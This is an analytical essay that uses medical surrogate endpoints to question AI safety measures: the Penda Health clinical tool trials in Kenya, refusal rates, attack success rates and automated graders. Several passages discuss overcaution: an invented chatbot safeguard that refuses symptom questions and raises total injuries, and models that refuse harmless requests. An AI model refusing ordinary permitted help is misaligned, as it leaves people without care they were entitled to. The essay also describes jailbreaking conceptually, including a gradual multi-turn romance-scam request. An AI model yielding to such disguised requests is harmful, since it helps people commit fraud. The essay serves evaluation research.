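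Many researchers regard blood pressure as the best indicator there is. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, calculated how much a drug must lower it to predict that the drug will prevent strokes. They used 18 randomised trials, with about 100,000 patients in total, that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. The thresholds were 7.1 mmHg for systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) and 2.4 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the lower number). A new drug that lowered systolic pressure by 10 mmHg more than placebo would therefore probably prevent strokes. A drug that lowered it by 4 mmHg might also prevent them, but the blood pressure result alone would not give enough assurance.

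The trial-level association was only 0.41 for systolic pressure and 0.64 for diastolic pressure. Even for this well-established surrogate, more than half of the variation in stroke prevention was unrelated to how far systolic pressure fell. Lassere and colleagues also could not find a threshold for deaths from cardiovascular disease or from all causes. Blood pressure is a reasonable surrogate for stroke but a much weaker one for death, so an indicator that predicts one harm may not predict another, even in the same patients. Someone who calls a chatbot safe because of its safety stops would need to specify which harms the stops are meant to predict.

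### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets describe several ways an indicator can mislead. They say they can only speculate about which one explains any particular failure, because doctors rarely understand a disease or drug completely.

An indicator may predict harm without being one of its causes. Smokers with yellow fingers have a high risk of lung cancer, but scrubbing their fingers won't reduce that risk. Suppose a chatbot's harmful conversations tend to be long because confused people ask more questions. Ending every conversation after ten messages would reduce the number of long conversations without improving the chatbot's advice.

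An intermediate indicator may cover only one of several paths to the harm. A filter that removes wrong drug doses from a chatbot's answers prevents some injuries, but if most injuries come from false reassurance, total harm will fall much less than the count of wrong doses. An indicator can also understate a benefit when a treatment works by a path that the indicator does not cover. A chatbot that persuades more people to see a doctor could save lives without changing the number of safety stops, and a tester who looked only at stops would think it useless.

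Fleming and DeMets consider it most important that a treatment may do harm by a route that has nothing to do with the disease or the indicator. They describe several drugs that improved the indicator while patients did no better or worse:

- Quinidine kept the heart in a normal rhythm for a year in 50 per cent of patients, compared with 25 per cent of those without it, but raised the death rate from 0.8 to 2.9 per cent.
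- Milrinone improved the heart's output and let patients with heart failure exercise more, but 29 per cent of those who took it in a later trial died, compared with 23 per cent on placebo.
- In 50 trials of cholesterol treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent. Deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, which left total deaths 1 per cent higher.

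Even an indicator on the only causal path to harm can mislead if the improvement is too small or too brief to matter. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets gave the example of new HIV drugs that greatly reduced the virus in patients' blood, but only for a short time. A warning that makes users careful only during their first week with a chatbot might likewise look effective in a one-week test.

### An invented example: a safeguard that raises total harm

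The numbers in this example are invented. A health chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, and graders find a dangerous answer in 200 of them. One in ten of these answers leads to a serious injury, for a total of 20 injuries. The developer then adds a safeguard that makes the chatbot decline questions about worrying symptoms and suggest seeing a doctor instead. Dangerous answers fall to 40, and the injuries they cause fall to four.

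However, the safeguard also turns away 400 people with an urgent problem whom the old chatbot would have sent straight to hospital. Most of them find help anyway, but 6 per cent take the refusal to mean that there is no hurry, wait too long and are seriously injured.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers (the indicator) | 200 | 40 |
| Injuries from dangerous answers | 20 | 4 |
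| Urgent cases turned away | 0 | 400 |
| Injuries from delay | 0 | 24 |
| Total injuries | 20 | 28 |

With the safeguard, the indicator improves by 80 per cent, but total injuries rise by 40 per cent. The indicator would have looked excellent before the change, because every injury the old chatbot caused followed a dangerous answer. The safeguard created a new way for people to be injured, which the graders were not counting.

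Dangerous answers do not meet Prentice's condition as an indicator of injury here. The old chatbot caused no injuries in 99,800 conversations without a dangerous answer, while the new one caused 24 in 99,960. Even when we know that a conversation contained no dangerous answer, we can therefore still learn something about the risk of injury from knowing which version produced it.

Graders who read 1,000 of the new version's conversations would have a 67 per cent chance of finding no dangerous answers at all.

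### The case for surrogates

The same invented chatbot also shows why testers use surrogates. A randomised trial would need about 7,400 conversations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in dangerous answers. It would need about 590,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting the rise in injuries, and testers would have to follow up the users. The smaller trial would be misleading about safety, but many developers could not run the larger one before release.

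Surrogates also save time, which matters when a disease takes years to kill or a company replaces its model every few months. Patients go without a good drug while researchers wait for enough of them to have strokes. Prentice adds that the final outcome can be expensive, uncomfortable or invasive to measure. Buyse (*Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, 2011) thinks Prentice's strict definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates.

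Some surrogates have proved fairly reliable. The trials that Lassere and colleagues collected covered every main class of blood pressure drug, including the calcium channel blockers, which Fleming and DeMets had worried might cause heart attacks. The case for cholesterol as a surrogate improved somewhat when a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin found a 25 per cent fall in cholesterol and a 30 per cent fall in total deaths. Fleming and DeMets point out that simvastatin may have saved lives partly through effects other than lowering cholesterol, and that an older drug that lowered cholesterol by the same amount might not have saved any.

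"Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?" (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) accepts surrogates in early trials, which test whether a treatment is promising enough to justify a large trial. It recommends that trials meant to settle whether patients benefit measure the final outcome itself, except in the rare cases where researchers have already validated the surrogate rigorously. This rule seems sensible for AI as well, and it leaves testers free to act on a bad result. If supervisors had to stop 20 of 100 conversations, the developer should pause the test without waiting for proof that stops predict injuries.

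### Why a single-arm test cannot validate a surrogate

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible reason to expect a link with the final outcome. The second is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual people, and the strongest is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in randomised trials. The safety stops in the AMIE study have only the weakest kind. A conversation bad enough to interrupt is plausibly more likely to hurt someone, but the researchers did not systematically record later harm.

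Even if they had recorded it, they could only have looked for an association in individual patients, and only if there had been some stops to compare. In a single-arm test everyone uses the same system, so Z has only one value and the test can't show whether the outcome still depends on Z once the indicator is known. The trial-level method needs αᵢ and βᵢ, which are differences between groups and can't be estimated from one group. The surrogate threshold is also a difference between groups, so even a validated surrogate is hard to use in a single-arm test.

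One randomised trial that measured both the indicator and the harm would supply one point on a graph of effects on harm against effects on the indicator. Buyse and colleagues note that predicting from a single point requires the strong assumption that the line also passes through zero. Researchers have begun to collect both measures for AI, for example with a tool meant to reduce clinical errors in Kenya, but establishing a trial-level association requires many such comparisons.

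The history of encainide and flecainide suggests that a larger single-arm test would not have helped much. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients, with no sign of the danger that CAST found in about 730 patients. It also reports that deaths from arrhythmia were unusually rare in CAST's placebo group, about as rare as in earlier trials of heart attack survivors with no extra heartbeats.

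Without a placebo group, the drugs tested in CAST might have appeared to do slightly more good than harm. In the trial, 4.5 per cent of patients on the drugs died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of the placebo group. But if extra heartbeats normally make such events almost four times as common, a rough calculation suggests that doctors relying on past records might have expected a rate of nearly 5 per cent without the drugs.

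Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, propose a way to estimate a treatment's effect from a single treated group. They train an AI model on untreated patients to predict a distant outcome, such as heart failure, from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then apply the model to recordings from before and after treatment and take the difference in predicted risk as the estimate.

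The estimate is correct only under six assumptions. One closely resembles Prentice's condition and requires that, once the recording is known, the outcome doesn't depend on whether the patient had the treatment. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption without final outcomes for treated patients, and that it requires much more than accurate prediction. When they can't justify it, they propose collecting a small number of actual outcomes and using them to correct the estimate.

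Testers of a chatbot could likewise follow up with some of their participants. This could reveal harms that the safety stops missed, as a doctor's survey answer did in AMIE's lymphoma case, but it would not validate safety stops as a surrogate for harm.

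## Did fewer clinical errors with an AI tool lead to better patient outcomes in Kenya?

Penda Health runs low-cost primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers have evaluated its AI tool, AI Consult, in two studies. In one, physicians counted errors in notes from the clinics. In the other, research assistants phoned patients to find out what had happened to them. Both studies had comparison groups, so they offer a check on whether fewer errors came with better patient outcomes.

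Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officer's notes during the visit, then shows a coloured signal. Green means it found no problems, and yellow means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still decides what to do.

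### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinical officers in each clinic to have the tool, and the analysis included 57 officers with it and 49 without it.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI Consult. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. After a first month of getting used to the tool, officers who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment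 error in every 14.

These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 3.8 per cent of those who answered in the group with the tool, and 4.3 per cent in the group without it, said they were not feeling better. The difference is not significant, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond. Most of the errors apparently did not stop people from recovering within a week. Some were serious, such as prescribing the wrong drug, but physicians could also record an error when an officer left out advice to the patient or a plan for follow-up.

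The tool did little to reduce treatment errors until Penda pushed its officers to use it. In the first month, these errors fell by only 4 per cent, with a confidence interval that included zero. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40 per cent to about 20 per cent. The 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the tool and Penda's campaign to get officers to resolve its warnings. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of the researchers and selected the physician panel.

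### Physicians and language models as graders

Korom and colleagues also gave the grading instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Both models generally found a larger improvement than the physicians did:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

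The models could grade every visit, so their confidence intervals are narrower than the physicians'. GPT-4.1's interval for treatment, 19 to 24 per cent, is entirely above the physicians' interval.

The physicians are an imperfect standard, because two of them rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on treatment was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each model agreed with the physicians about the history slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. Korom and colleagues suggest that models could take over much of the grading once researchers have checked them against physicians on a sample of visits.

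There are two plausible reasons why the models found more improvement. First, the physicians' ratings may have been noisy. Random mistakes in grading make two groups look more alike than they are, so a more consistent grader would find a bigger difference. The second reason, which Korom and colleagues raise, is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Officers with AI Consult revised their notes in response to a language model's criticism, and another model from the same company may well give the revised notes higher ratings.

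The second explanation seems to fit the table better. The physicians were about equally inconsistent in all four categories, so noise should have shrunk all four effects by a similar degree. But the models' results differ most from the physicians' for history and treatment, where an omission from the notes can count as an error. Officers with the tool also wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. The physicians' intervals are too wide to be sure which explanation is right. Still, a model's ratings can match physicians' on which notes are poor and overstate how much a tool has improved them.

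### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial of patient outcomes in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, excluding those who needed immediate emergency care. They randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to later patients treated without the tool.

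The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered return visits with unresolved symptoms, the need for unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which kind of officer they had seen. Two family physicians, who also didn't know this, then judged each reported event.

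The adjusted odds ratio in the table compares the two groups after allowing for differences between clinics and between officers. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with AI Consult.

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
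| Correct antibiotic treatment of fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the notes clearly improved. A panel of six family physicians graded 2,000 visits without knowing whether the officer had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

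The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whichever officer they saw, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

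The adjusted ratio is probably the better guide. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates toward one another, so their agreement is less impressive. Any sign of benefit comes from the adjustment, because the AI group had eight more patients with treatment failures than the comparison group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, and a reader could easily mistake this for a lower count in the AI group.

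### Do better notes mean better care?

One explanation for the result is that graders' opinions of notes are a poor guide to how well patients are treated. The best evidence for this comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), which tested a similar tool at two clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, then graded both versions of the plan. For 491 of the patients, the order of the two versions was properly random, so the physician did not know which was which.

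The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients after reading the feedback. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes rated the revised plans higher, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback also led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. The health workers did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

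Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has only the notes can judge whether they are consistent, but not what the health worker missed or left out. If a health worker overlooks a patient's stiff neck and writes a tidy plan for treating flu, the reviewer will approve the plan, but a physician who has examined the patient will not. In that case, the indicator fails to measure the quality of treatment, whether or not better treatment leads to better health.

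This should lower confidence in the graded notes from Kenya, though by less than if it had happened there. The Nigerian health workers had less clinical training than Penda's officers, the tool was a prototype, and the workers would normally have referred many of the patients to a physician. The working paper has also not been peer reviewed. But in the Kenyan trial, too, the graded notes improved while the researchers found no clear change in how officers treated fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. AI Consult also made it easy for officers to copy its suggestions into the record, which could raise a note's score without changing the patient's care.

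### Was the benefit too small to detect?

The trial may also have been too small. Its researchers chose the number of patients needed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. That was a large effect to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13 per cent in the earlier study. However, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) shows that PATH, the trial's sponsor, had published its plans in March 2025, before the results of that study came out.

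Suppose the tool really reduces treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The part in square brackets comes to 0.0196 + 0.0157 = 0.0353. Dividing by 0.004² gives about 2,200, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 17,300 patients in each group.

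This calculation treats every patient as independent. The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 to account for patients who shared an officer, which would raise the figure to about 26,000 in each group. With about 4,700 patients in each group, the trial had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting such a benefit.

The next table applies the same formula to other possible benefits:

| Benefit to detect | Patients per group | Allowing for clustering |
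|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures halve, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| They fall by a fifth, to 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |
| They fall by 13%, to 1.74% | 42,600 | 64,000 |
| They fall by 6.5%, to 1.87% | 176,000 | 264,000 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions fall by a quarter, 0.37% to 0.27% | 60,000 | 90,000 |

The third row assumes that treatment failures fall as much as treatment errors did in the first study. The fourth assumes that only half of the failures result from errors that the tool could prevent. This may be more realistic, because many of Penda's patients have infections that will clear up or persist regardless of what the officer prescribes. Halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

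Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by two outside academics suggesting that detecting modest differences in serious outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients in total. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told Michigan Public the figure was about 139,000. These estimates are plausible, since the last row of the table comes to 120,000 in total before accounting for clustering. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

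The tool might have had a larger effect if officers had followed it more closely. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases. Penda's clinics also have regular audits and feedback, which probably left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic.

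The trial's confidence interval makes a halving of treatment failures unlikely, but it easily includes a 13 per cent reduction and also includes no benefit. The central estimate, a 23 per cent reduction, is larger than the reduction in treatment errors, which is reason to suspect that chance inflated it. The Kenyan research provides one imprecise data point on whether graded errors are a valid surrogate for patient outcomes.

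### Was the outcome measure too blunt?

The treatment failure total counts a patient who comes back with a lingering cough the same as one who dies. Return visits can also be a sign of good care. In the first study, officers with AI Consult were less likely to leave out advice and follow-up plans. When a mother brings her child back because an officer rightly told her to return if the fever lasted three days, the visit may count as a treatment failure.

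Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients whose medicines a physician had judged inappropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect antibiotics for a cold may be more satisfied when they get them. If an AI tool led officers to stop prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, more patients could therefore seek care elsewhere.

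The two-week limit also excludes most of the benefit of treating chronic disease. Someone who starts taking blood pressure tablets after a visit to Penda might avoid a stroke ten years later, but a phone call on day 14 is too early to detect that. However, the trial gives little sign of such a benefit, since officers with the tool diagnosed high blood pressure and started treating it no more often than those without it.

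The trial's outcome measure was insensitive and probably hid some benefits and harms, but a more sensitive one would not have made the result conclusive. Deaths and hospital admissions are unambiguous, but there were only 31 among the patients in the main analysis. As a middle option, a second clinician could examine patients a few days later and check for missed illnesses. This would cost more than a phone call but depend less on the quality of the first clinician's notes.

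The three explanations could all be true, and the trial can't distinguish between them. The sample size alone would explain why a modest benefit would not show up. The Nigerian study is a separate reason to doubt that patients benefited as much as the improvement in the notes suggests.

### What "safe" means in the trial's conclusion

According to the trial's summary, AI assistance "was safe". The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. If the reviewers would have recognised every serious harm caused by the tool, finding none among 4,693 patients puts the rate of such harm below about 1 in 1,600. But, as with fialuridine, such case-by-case judgements are unreliable when patients are already ill.

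Comparing the groups avoids that problem, but the comparison is more reassuring for some outcomes than for others. For treatment failure, the adjusted results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which is fairly good evidence against a large increase. The raw counts, however, are compatible with about seven more per 1,000, even before accounting for clustering. For death or hospital admission, the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented more than half of these events or nearly doubled them.

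Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that the trial was not large enough to detect rare severe harms, that the lack of an observed difference is not "evidence of safety equivalence", and that they had not set a limit beforehand for how much worse the tool could be. A more accurate summary than "safe" would be "no sign of harm in about 4,700 patients whose clinical officers could overrule the tool". The University of Birmingham calls the tool safe at the start of its release, though it also quotes Mateen's more careful statement that the tool "appears safe".

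The panel found 42 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Because it reviewed only red alerts, it could not find cases where the tool showed green but should have raised an alarm. Such cases may be common. In the first study, physicians found a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits where the tool's last signal about treatment was green.

Penda had run a much smaller safety check on an earlier version of AI Consult in 2024, in which its own quality team scored the tool's advice in 99 randomly chosen visits and found none of it unsafe. Korom and colleagues write that this helped give Penda the confidence to develop the tool further. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review by independent physicians of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The physicians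 found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8 per cent) and considered it a major concern in 37.

If 7.8 per cent of the advice was harmful, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 samples, so chance is unlikely to explain why the audit found none. The reviewers may have been stricter than Penda's team, or the advice may have been different, since they looked only at the tool's most detailed kind of feedback. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the absence of major concerns, since a sample of that size would contain none about 8 per cent of the time. Officers had included at least part of the harmful advice in their final notes in 67 of the 115 visits, although follow-up reviews did not find that any patient had been hurt.

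## What do refusal rates, attack success rates and graded answers measure?

In Kenya, physicians graded notes about real patients. Most safety scores for language models are further removed from harm, because testers make up the prompts and nobody acts on the answers. Testers choose prompts to represent their idea of harm, collect the model's answers, have a person or another model judge each one, and report a percentage. If the prompts ask for something dangerous and the graders look for refusals, the percentage is a refusal rate. An attack success rate usually measures how often testers get around the model's safeguards by disguising a harmful request, which is called "jailbreaking".

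Yu and colleagues call such a score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because the prompts stand in for the harm and the score stands in for the model's behaviour. Either substitution can weaken construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed separate mild harms from severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. On the 174 that do not separate them, a crude joke and working instructions for a weapon may each count as one failure. The "truth" a score is meant to approximate is typically an automated grader's verdict, and very few benchmarks include a check of scores against real-world outcomes.

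### Refusing is not the same as being safe

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives safety tests the broad aim of showing whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The post is a set of recommendations based on the company's experience, though some press reports call it a research paper.

By that definition, a refusal can be a failure. A model that declined every question about suicide would do very well on a refusal test, but it would give a person in crisis no support and no advice on where to find it. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. A model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 40 per cent of harmless ones is not obviously safer than one that refuses 95 per cent and 2 per cent respectively.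 If the harmless requests include questions about drug doses, the first model may do more damage.

Refusals also complicate tests of accuracy. When OpenAI tested its competitor Anthropic's models for false statements, the models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's own models declined less often and made more things up. Anthropic's models would therefore do better on a count of false statements, but might not on a count of useful answers.

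A system can also avoid causing harm because it is incompetent. RoboHarm, a test of AI models that control robots, covered three models and five tasks, with 20 trials each. One model never refused but rarely completed a task, so someone who counted only completed harms would have rated it fairly safe.

The invented figures below separate willingness from ability:

| | Refuses | Succeeds when it tries | Harmful tasks completed per 100 requests |
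|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| Skilled robot | 80% | 90% | 18 |
| Clumsy robot after a hardware upgrade | 0% | 90% | 90 |

A robot too clumsy to complete harmful tasks is less dangerous today, and a low count of completions correctly reflects that. But the count gives no reason to expect the next version to be safe, and robots tend to become more skilled. Testers can distinguish clumsiness from refusal by recording refusals, attempts and completions separately, and by including harmless tasks of the same difficulty to see what the robot can do.

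The same problem arises with text. A model may agree to explain how to make a poison and then get the chemistry wrong. A grader looking for refusals would mark this as a safety failure, but one looking for usable instructions would not. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cites research that distinguishes breaking a safeguard from getting an informative and reliable answer.

### Are the prompts harmful, and does anyone send them?

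Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined the prompts behind some published attack success rates. One earlier study used 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies restrict. Even without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them. These rates are less alarming than they sound because some of the prompts are harmless. Those on adult content, for example, include a request for tips on using dating apps, which would not break any reasonable reading of the companies' rules.

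The same study reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly asked for something the policy banned, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the models break OpenAI's rules.

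Harmful test prompts can also be unlike anything real users send, as Kaur's comparison of attack prompts with ordinary chatbot queries suggested. Real attackers' prompts may resemble the test prompts more than ordinary queries do, so a better comparison would use a large sample of real attacks.

How often people ask about each subject matters too. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of prompts a model does not refuse by the share of real queries that fall in the same category. They take refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from one benchmark, and the frequency of each category from a public collection of conversations. Their formula gives these results:

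| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Queries answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper itself gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, apparently because the calculation swapped the two categories' frequencies. Even with the corrected figures, refusal rates that differ by less than 20 percentage points can accompany exposure that differs several hundredfold.

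The formula assumes that a model refuses real queries as often as benchmark prompts in the same category, which is the point in doubt. It also ignores severity, though eleven bad answers about self-harm could matter more than 9,000 erotic stories.

In a second illustration, Yu and colleagues do include severity. They wrote scenarios in which American teenagers talk to a chatbot about their mental health, and estimated the potential harm from poor responses in the scenarios about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated monthly burden of harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assumed that it had 59 per cent of the users and Claude had 3 per cent. Per conversation, their figures imply a burden about one and a half times as large for Claude. A parent choosing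 a chatbot would care about the burden per conversation, and a health official might care more about the total. The researchers stress that their estimates are not counts of people harmed.

### One message or a whole conversation

Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the benchmarks test a model with single messages. Real users ask follow-up questions, and people with bad intentions can approach a harmful request gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user seems to want help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks innocent, but together they make it clear that the user is planning a romance scam.

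Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. Anthropic then counts the whole conversation as a failure if any of the tested model's replies is inappropriate. This rule makes sense when one bad reply is enough to do harm, but it makes long conversations harder to pass. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of a bad reply to each message, it would fail 2 per cent of single-message tests but about 18 per cent of ten-message conversations, even though its behaviour was no worse.

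Measurements by Cisco, which sells security products for AI, suggest that single-message tests and conversation tests cannot replace each other. For eight of 15 models, the attack success rates on the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points, and neither test consistently gave the higher rate. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, attacks succeeded in 34 per cent of single messages but only 8 per cent of conversations, the lowest conversation rate of any model. If the conversations had opened with the same attacks as the single-message test, they should have succeeded at least as often. The two tests therefore presumably used different attacks, so the gap does not measure the effect of conversation length alone.

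### Written patients and real people

ChatGPT Health underrated 52 per cent of emergencies in a test that graded its answers to written descriptions of patients, known as vignettes. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers collected 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's race and what friends said about the symptoms.

The 52 per cent score is better grounded than most, because clinicians had decided the right level of urgency for each case and a wrong answer could clearly lead to harm. But it doesn't measure the share of people with emergencies whom the chatbot would put in danger, which also depends on which emergencies they have, what they type, whether they follow the advice and what they would have done without it.

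OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect typical use is therefore a fair reason not to read 52 per cent as a real-world rate. In ordinary use, a person may add a symptom when the chatbot asks about it. But the objection does not show that typical use is safer. A frightened person at home may leave out the most important detail, which a clinician writing a vignette would know to include.

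Researchers at the University of Oxford measured how much difference the person using a model can make. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or a source of their choice. They also gave the situations directly to the models.

| | Model alone | People using a model |
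|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better on either measure than people who used other sources. Some gave the model incomplete information, and some did not follow its correct suggestion.

The 94.9 per cent is a correct measurement of what the models could infer from a complete description, and is misleading only as a prediction of how well people will do with the models' help. The models did much worse at judging whether to call an ambulance, which usually matters more for safety than naming the disease. They were right about that little more than half the time, even without a human user.

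The trial's participants were acting out an illness they had read about, so they could not check how the pain felt and had less reason to try hard. Real patients might therefore do better, or worse if they are panicking. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. These limits make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but the gap is so large that they could not easily account for all of it.

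The Oxford researchers also tried replacing the human participants with simulated ones, but the simulations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's recommendation. An AI model playing a confused patient probably gives clearer explanations than a real patient would, though one playing a scammer may be realistic enough to expose a weakness, since a scammer tries to be clear about what he wants.

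### What graders count

Most large tests use another language model to judge whether a model's answer was harmful, because experts are slow and expensive. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that popular automated graders define a successful jailbreak differently. One grader may therefore count an answer as a success when another doesn't, and an attack can seem to improve between two papers only because the second used a different grader.

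Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that automated graders may favour long answers, and may pass an answer containing harmful information because it also contains a safety warning. People checking a grader often use small samples. In Yu and colleagues' test of teenage mental health, the grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 answers, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 90 per cent.

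Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors feed into a score. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags as harmful.

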